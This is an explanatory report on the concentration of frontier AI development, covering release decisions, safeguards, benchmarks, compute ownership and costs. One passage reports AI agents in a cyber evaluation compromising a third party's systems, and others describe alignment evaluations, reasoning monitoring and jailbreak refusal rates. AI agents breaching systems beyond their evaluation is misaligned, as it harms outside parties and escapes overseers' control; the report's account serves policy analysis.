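# Frontier AI in Few Hands: How Release Decisions by a Small Number of Firms Create Sudden Capability Jumps

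## What frontier models are and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions, draft a contract and operate a web browser. Most people use these models through chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor. A frontier developer is an organisation that can train such a model, not just use or adapt one. A firm that builds a legal research tool on somebody else's frontier model is a customer of a frontier developer. Statutes that use the term "frontier developer" define it in different ways.

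### Training, compute and weights

A frontier chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. In pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make later predictions slightly better. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use this later training to teach the model which requests to refuse.

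All of this takes computing power, or compute, on a scale that few other civilian projects need. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas. Answering a single user's request takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so an organisation that could not afford to train a frontier model may still be able to run a copy of one.

Training a model produces a file of weights. Industry estimates put Anthropic's largest models in the trillions of parameters, but *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of the June 2026 Claude models as undisclosed. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

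### Access and safeguards

Most frontier developers keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own servers or a cloud partner's. Users send requests over the internet, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can charge for each request, block requests, update the model or close a user's account. Developers can instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but they cannot undo the release.

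A company may publish the weights of one model and offer another only through its servers. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and two days later it released the stronger GPT-5 through its servers only. Other models are never released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, lists DeepMind's Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022) as unreleased. A release decision is the developer's choice of when a model becomes available, to whom, and with which safeguards. A restricted release gives access only to selected organisations, such as software maintainers or infrastructure operators.

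OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that check for signs of misuse), and later detection and disruption of abuse. The company also restricts the model's help more strictly for accounts it considers higher risk. No single layer stops all misuse. For example, on OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the trained-in refusals remain, because the classifiers run on the developer's servers.

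A safeguard can also reroute a request instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reported that Fable's safeguards send most research biology questions and many cybersecurity prompts to an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Two people using the same underlying model can therefore have access to quite different capabilities, depending on safeguards that Anthropic controls.

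### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers and outside testers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful over time. Once the best models score near 100%, their scores no longer show which is better. Tasks that have long been public may also appear in the training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

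Both problems showed up when OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Because Astra's training data might have included the older flaws, OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Astra's score was about a quarter higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's on the original test and about seven times as high on the newer one, though the newer test had only 20 items.

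The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for general capability, and it pools many benchmarks (41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique from school examinations, item response theory, which allows a comparison between pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and a statistical fit finds the values that best match all the observed scores together under this formula:

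expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast the expected score rises from there as capability increases.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

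The index can miss differences between models that matter for security. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to popular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. If so, the gap between open and closed models is wider than the scores show. A broad average can also hide a large gain in one field. On a different composite, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 (quoted in Willison, 2026), but on the fresh cyber test they scored 39.0% and 5.5%.

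### The developers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field. Anthropic released its top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. OpenAI followed with two models on 17 November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini series.

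Meta, with Muse Spark, and xAI, with Grok, are close behind, but the order is not stable. Willison also recorded that in early September Meta's then-new Muse Spark 1.3 ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Version numbers go out of date even faster. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November.

The leading open-weight developers are the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and Moonshot (Kimi). In Epoch AI's table of scores up to December 2025, the best open-weight model from each had an ECI of about 145, compared with 154 for the leader at the time, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. An open-weight developer may still keep the weights of some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

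### One model's path from training to the public

OpenAI published enough about GPT-6 Astra to follow it from the training run to paying customers.

OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after AI agents taking one of its cyber evaluations compromised a third party's systems. Astra was not involved in the episode, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, after the model-hosting firm. OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring during the pause. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. These were for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted the large one on 28 August.

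Developers normally use a new model inside the company before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of Astra. This evaluation checks whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored its full working record, including its written reasoning.

OpenAI also tested Astra for dangerous capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for such capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a stated goal. OpenAI concluded from benchmarks and expert-led trials that Astra was its first model to reach this level. OpenAI's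 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes outside alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach a Critical rating, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks.

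On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that this was meant to give businesses time to address vulnerabilities, and compared it to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos earlier in the year. OpenAI promised access "over the coming days" to subscribers on its paid ChatGPT plans and to developers through its API and two outside cloud services. The launch version would review and patch code but refused more advanced security work, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for that work, with wider access for defenders to follow in the coming weeks.

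For at least those weeks of delay, Astra existed but the public could not use it. The public frontier is the best capability available to the general public at a given date, and the private frontier is the best capability that exists inside any developer at that date, released or not. In Astra's case, the size and duration of the gap between the two depended on decisions OpenAI made under its own framework. The staged rollout is also not a fixed procedure. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, when GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, it reached the company's ChatGPT Work product, its coding tool and its API simultaneously.

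### The argument about release decisions

The worry about this arrangement is that a handful of companies set the moments at which the rest of the world must cope with new capabilities. As an argument it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a few firms can build frontier models.
2. Those firms largely decide when, and to whom, new capability becomes available.
3. Capability therefore reaches the world in steps.
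4. Defences adapt more slowly than the steps arrive.

Conclusion: release decisions need some governance from outside the firms that make them.

When only a few firms can build frontier models, one firm's decision to release or withhold a model can determine whether the public gets more capable AI. If dozens of organisations could build them, that decision would change little, since another organisation would soon offer an equivalent model.

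Every release is a step, in that it lets people do something they could not do the day before. A step counts as a capability jump only if the gain from one model to the next is clearly larger than the previous trend predicts for the time elapsed. Progress could arrive in many small steps without a single jump, and a security team that plans from the trend would have much less trouble with small steps than with a jump.

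"Defences" covers mainly software patches, but also the slower work of hiring security staff, replacing old equipment and rewriting emergency plans. The premise compares two speeds, so whether it is true depends on how quickly defenders work and how much warning they get. A developer that gives defenders early access increases their warning time but doesn't make them work faster.

The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that outside control is worth the delays it can cause to useful tools, including tools that defenders want. Someone who accepts all four premises might still think those delays too harmful. The word "some" is also broad, since it covers both a duty to publish test results and a government's power to stop a release.

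## How concentrated frontier development is

The argument's first premise is that only a few firms can build frontier models. Published figures on this appear to conflict because they measure different things. By one count, frontier development in 2025 was as dispersed as a market of twenty equal firms, while by another, three developers hold all the top places.

Concentration is how much of a total a few actors account for, whether that total is models, chips, revenue or user requests. A field can be concentrated by one of these measures but not by another.

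### Development, supply and control

In *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, Barnett (2024) separated three meanings of concentration that people often confuse. Development is concentrated if a few organisations produse most of the leading models. Supply is concentrated if a few companies run the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated if a few people or governments direct AI systems and choose their tasks. The extremes of control range from a single head of state commanding every major system to billions of users each giving their own instructions.

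The three can vary independently. If one developer licensed its model to hundreds of hosting companies, development would remain concentrated but supply could be dispersed. Open-weight models already allow something like this. Fireworks, which hosts such models, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put that at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, excluding ChatGPT.

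In October 2024, Barnett saw clear signs that development was concentrating and moderately strong evidence that supply was too, but found that control remained diffuse. Premise 1 concerns only development, but control is less diffuse than one might assume from the number of users, because the developer's safeguards limit what those users can do. For example, Anthropic decides which tasks from Claude Fable users go to an older model.

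### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the concentration ratio

Competition economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all participants:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Twenty equal firms with 5 percent each score 20 × 25 = 500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 for the four firms and 20 for the twenty.

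The concentration ratio, a simpler measure, adds up the shares of the largest few firms, so the three-firm ratio is 90% in the first market and 15% in the second. It doesn't reflect how those firms divide that total. A market with one firm at 80%, two at 5% and ten at 1% also has a three-firm ratio of 90%, but its HHI is 6,460.

Since 2023, US merger guidelines have treated a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. A score of 1,800 corresponds to between five and six firms of equal size. The agencies chose the threshold for judging mergers, so it has no special meaning for security.

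### From chips to users

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the HHI to the whole AI supply chain, using data as of July 2026. The paper leaves out the squared market shares of small firms that its sources report only as a group, so its scores are lower bounds.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
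| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | not reported | about 490 |

Concentration is highest in the physical inputs and lowest among the models. For AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, Akimitsu gives only one firm's share, about 86%. That share alone adds nearly 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026.

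Whether cloud computing counts as highly concentrated depends on the measure. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) calls it highly concentrated because Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of it, but its HHI is below the American threshold. The shares Corrigan gives for February 2024 (31, 24 and 11 percent) produce an HHI of at least 1,658, compared with Akimitsu's 1,410 for 2025, so the market may also have become slightly less concentrated.

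The usage figure is weaker evidence. It comes from a single day's traffic, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity there that month, and people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly don't appear in the data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined OpenRouter in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and judged its selection of users and models too limited, with figures skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere.

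One study counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads, those from American developers for 15.8%, and those from users with no affiliation for 33.8%. This is good evidence that the supply of open-weight models has dispersed, but it provides no evidence about closed models, because the public can't download them.

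### Who owns and who uses AI compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The ownership index would be at least 1,150 even if the other four had divided their 46% equally.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the developers that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and serving users in December 2025. It gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, which express a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s.

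| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

If we treat the medians as shares of the five-firm total, the HHI is about 2,220, above the American threshold. The score is high mostly because the calculation excludes everyone else, since even five equal firms would score 2,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The same five firms hold 38% of that total and contribute only about 325 points to the index. The rest runs recommendation systems, image generators, smaller developers'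 models and much else.

Those other users matter when assessing who might enter the field, because chips that run an advertising system could in principle train a language model. But owning such chips does not make a company a frontier developer today.

The leaders' share of AI compute also seems to be rising. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and that their use grows a third faster than the world total. At that rate, their share would double in two and a half years. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists its spending as growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

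AI compute is far more concentrated by country. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) sort chips by location instead of owner, and report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has a computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power each building could supply to its computers, then worked out which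 Huawei chips probably filled the buildings. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028.

A single site can't represent a whole country, since a developer may spread its work over several, but national figures point the same way. China's shortage appears to be more in chips than in buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of data centres of every kind at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. In AI chips, by contrast, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia.

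### Why release counts and top scores disagree

Chinese organisations released nearly half of the frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025 (79 of 164) with perhaps a tenth of the compute. American organisations released 68 and the rest of the world 17. The Chinese and American shares alone bring the concentration index by country above 4,000, while the index by developer is only about 490. Releases were therefore spread across many developers but highly concentrated by country. The country index for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, but it is based on only 23 models.

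A release count weights every model equally, so a developer that publishes six ordinary models in a year gets six times the share of one that publishes a single outstanding model. The sample averages about three models a week, so it must include many that were well behind the leader when they were released. The count also omits models that developers have built but not released, which make up the private frontier.

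Suppose twenty developers each release one model in a year, and two tie for the highest score while the others are some months behind. The index is 500 if it counts every release and 5,000 if it counts only the two models with the top score.

The actual history looks more like the second calculation. Epoch AI's list of models that set records on the ECI starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024. OpenAI made four of the first five models on the list, and Google DeepMind made the other. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the next spot at 166. Fable 5.2 then set a new record of 174 in November.

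None of the three leads in everything. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra first topped the index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A single field can therefore have only one leader.

### Many capable developers, two or three leaders

Whether frontier development is concentrated in the sense that matters for security depends on how easily one model can substitute for another. In merger economics, Akimitsu writes, a concentration figure is informative when the market's boundary falls where substitution is hard, and misleading when the boundary is too broad. Dozens of models can substitute for one another in drafting a letter, but they may not in finding flaws in well-defended software, even when their general scores are equal. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on one general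 index but scored far apart on OpenAI's fresh cyber test.

The relevant number for security is how many developers can supply a given capability on a given date. When a capability is new, that number may be one. It grows when another developer or an open-weight model matches the capability, and the time this takes is called the follower lag. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A field can be highly concentrated during those months and quite open afterwards.

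One objection is that no developer leads for long enough for this concentration to matter. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. Corrigan recounts that in the mid-twentieth century AT&T withheld the answering machine and the speakerphone, both of which it had invented, because it feared they would damage its business. Its telephone monopoly allowed it to do so. A frontier developer that shelves a model, by contrast, has to expect a rival to sell something similar within months.

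The objection is right that firms have less power to withhold a new capability, but they have as much power as before to release one. Any one of three leaders can release a capability on its own, so it stays unreleased only if all three hold back. Competition among them makes release come sooner, but nobody outside the firms has a say in the timing.

Premise 1 fails for capabilities that have already spread. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. That capability would remain available even if the three leading firms stopped releasing models.

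Relying on a few suppliers creates a different security problem. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers sell nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. As a precedent, he cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. He grants that large firms are better equipped to compete with China, but argues that shielding them from competition would make them complacent. More suppliers would reduce the risk of a shared failure, but if they all resold the same three developers' models, they would do little about the shared weaknesses or the timing of new capabilities.

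Premise 1 therefore holds for the newest capabilities and for a limited time. It would fail if about ten developers routinely matched each record within days. That looks unlikely soon, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute capacity faster than the industry as a whole.

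## Why so few firms can build frontier models

Frontier developers spend billions of dollars on a model before it earns anything, and very little on each answer it gives afterwards. Industries with that cost structure tend to have few firms. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), which Akimitsu calls the most rigorous economic work on the model market, found strong pressures towards concentration, although the market was fiercely competitive at the time.

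### Fixed costs and market size

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts: a one-time cost for pre-training, a much smaller fixed cost each time the developer adapts the model to a particular field, and a low running cost for every request. Because pre-training is the largest cost and doesn't depend on the number of customers, the average cost per request falls as use grows, which economists call an economy of scale. Developers also benefit from an economy of scope. The same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so customers in many industries share the cost of training it. A firm that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from them.

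As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model that costs $5 billion to build and $2 per million tokens to serve. If the developer sells Q units of a million tokens each, then

average cost per unit = $5 billion / Q + $2

At one billion units the average cost is $7, and at ten billion it is $2.50. Ten billion units is a realistic volume, since the hosting company Fireworks processes that much in about eight months. If the market price is $3, a developer that sells ten billion units earns $5 billion in profit. A rival with an equally good and equally expensive model that sells only one billion units loses $4 billion, because it has too few customers to share the cost.

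The same arithmetic limits how many developers a market can support. Suppose customers pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $5 billion a year on a new model. Four developers can break even. If the cost of a competitive model rises to $10 billion, only two can, unless the market grows as well. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They also saw that better models would enlarge the market, but could not tell whether the cost of competing or the expected profits would grow faster.

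Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its revenue was about $4.5 billion in 2025 and $17.0 billion in that quarter alone. Even so, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to that short-term compute. Demand has so far grown fast enough to keep several developers in the race, but even a leading developer is not reliably profitable.

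### The cost of staying at the frontier

Estimates of what a frontier model costs differ mainly because some cover only the final training run. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of that run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), and projected runs above $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run on record cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. At that rate, the cost about doubled each year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's 2024 interval. The estimates are uncertain, and developers disclose little about their newest models, so the true cost may be higher.

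Many large companies could afford a few hundred million dollars, but the final training run is a minority of what developers spend on research compute. Epoch AI found this at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes on experiments, including failed ones. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving users, so roughly 60% of its compute bill that year did not depend on how many customers it had. An entrant must fund a research programme of this kind and keep funding it as each model becomes outdated.

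A firm also needs data centres to run the experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would cost about $72 billion to build at the same price. Renting avoids the construction cost but is still expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending approximately $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

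### Commitments made years ahead

Developers also have to reserve compute long before they know what it will earn. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives $517 billion as an upper estimate of Anthropic's compute deals in the eleven months to August 2026. The Information reported the same figure in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing have since given larger totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a range of $542 billion to $567 billion from the October prospectus. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. The totals may cover different kinds of contract, so some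 of the increase may not be new capacity.

Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in obligations, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments slightly exceed a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet its obligations only if it keeps growing or raising money.

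Contracts like these make it harder for new firms to enter, because they take up capacity that an entrant might have rented and set how large a commitment suppliers may expect from a new customer. They could also cause a leading firm to fail. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed bills with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Some agreements may require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it could still pay if demand fell short.

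Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic's expansion that money is not the company's immediate constraint. The wider supply of finance is less secure. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, these companies, which build most of the data centres, would have to draw on savings or outside funding to keep up the pace.

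### Chips and suppliers that are also rivals

An entrant with enough money may still be unable to get the chips. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that this was still too little to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand still exceeded supply in November. In a shortage, existing contracts and relationships matter as well as price. According to Akimitsu, the materials and machines used to make the chips are each a small share of the final cost, so a price rise does little damage, but losing the supply altogether could stop production.

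The supply of AI chips is growing despite the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia also has more competition than its market share suggests. Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google and AMD as well as Nvidia, using software that took it years to build. A newcomer could find suppliers, but it would have to outbid or wait behind customers that have already reserved much of the suppliers' output.

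The largest cloud companies also make it harder to say which AI firms are independent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, and according to Forlini, they also compete with it, invest in it and buy its models. The prospectus warns that they could put their own needs first and could learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of Korinek and Vipra's paper, describes a more extreme possibility called foreclosure, in which a company that controls an essential input keeps it from its rivals. Corrigan argues that large technology companies can already pick winners through their control of computing, data, models and the channels that bring products to users.

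A developer that rents its compute can lose it at short notice. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, agreed in May to rent compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until 2029. According to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, which is very little time to replace a data centre.

But suppliers also depend on the AI firms they serve. Reuters' *Anthropic Commits $200 Billion to Google's Cloud and Chips* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic's five-year commitment made up more than 40% of the future cloud revenue that Google had under contract. Google would lose a great deal by cutting Anthropic off, even though doing so would remove a competitor to Gemini. SpaceX also chose to rent chips to a rival when it could have kept them all for Grok. Suppliers could still cut rivals off, but so far they have preferred the revenue.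 Anthropic is nevertheless trying to reduce the risk by leasing its own data centres from partners, for $125.2 billion over five years.

### Scarce staff and data

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and learning how takes years. Korinek and Vipra argue that these people prefer to work where compute is plentiful and alongside others at the frontier, so a new firm has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing key frontier models.

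Unlike data centres, staff can leave and start a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within three years it briefly had the top-rated model. When staff move from start-ups to large firms, the number of developers can shrink. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had been training its own models, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think an important factor in all three deals was the realisation that the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

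Data is probably a weaker barrier, though incumbents have two advantages. They collected much of the public web before its owners objected. A count cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79% of American news sites came to block OpenAI's data-collecting software. Incumbents can also train on their users' requests and corrections, which improves the model and attracts more users, who supply more data. Korinek and Vipra doubt that this loop drives much of the improvement in models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before, the lagging firm gains more from new data than the leader does. Developers can replace some human data with model-generated text or practice in simulated environments, but both take compute, so developers who rely on them need more chips.

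User habit also helps incumbents, because people who have learned one system may not bother to switch. This protects revenue more than technical leadership, and it matters less for companies that use models through an API and can send their requests to another provider.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Frontier developers can use their models to help build the next ones, an advantage that earlier technology companies had only in a weak form. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models than its competitors can produce its next model sooner, and that model then speeds up the development of the one after it. If further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader could pull ahead permanently.

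In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at OpenAI's API prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

That figure measures how much researchers use agents, not how much sooner the next model arrives, and some of the extra use may produce little of value. Faster coding also helps less when researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments, which take most of the research compute.

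More importantly, rivals can buy much of the same help. When OpenAI releases a model, a competitor's engineers can use it too, although they pay the list price while OpenAI pays only the running cost. Rivals can't buy access to a model before its release, however, so the gap between the private and public frontiers gives its developer a further advantage. A developer that delays a release for safety reasons also gets a period in which only its own researchers have the better tool. For GPT-6 Astra, that period lasted at least several weeks. If agents made research several times faster, a lead of a few weeks could matter much more than it does now.

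So far no firm has built a lasting lead, and leads on the ECI have been short since GPT-4. Agents were less useful for most of that period than they are today, so this record is only modest evidence about the next few years.

### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

The falling cost of reaching a given level of capability is the most important force against concentration. It falls because chips improve and researchers find training methods that need fewer calculations. GPT-4 had no equal when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, but a year later 14 companies had surpassed it.

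Even so, the frontier stays out of reach. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the cost of matching a given model halves every year while the cost of building the best model doubles. After three years, a follower can match a $1 billion model for $125 million, but a new frontier model costs $8 billion. Both trends can continue for a long time, and together they produce today's field, in which many developers are a few months behind two or three leaders.

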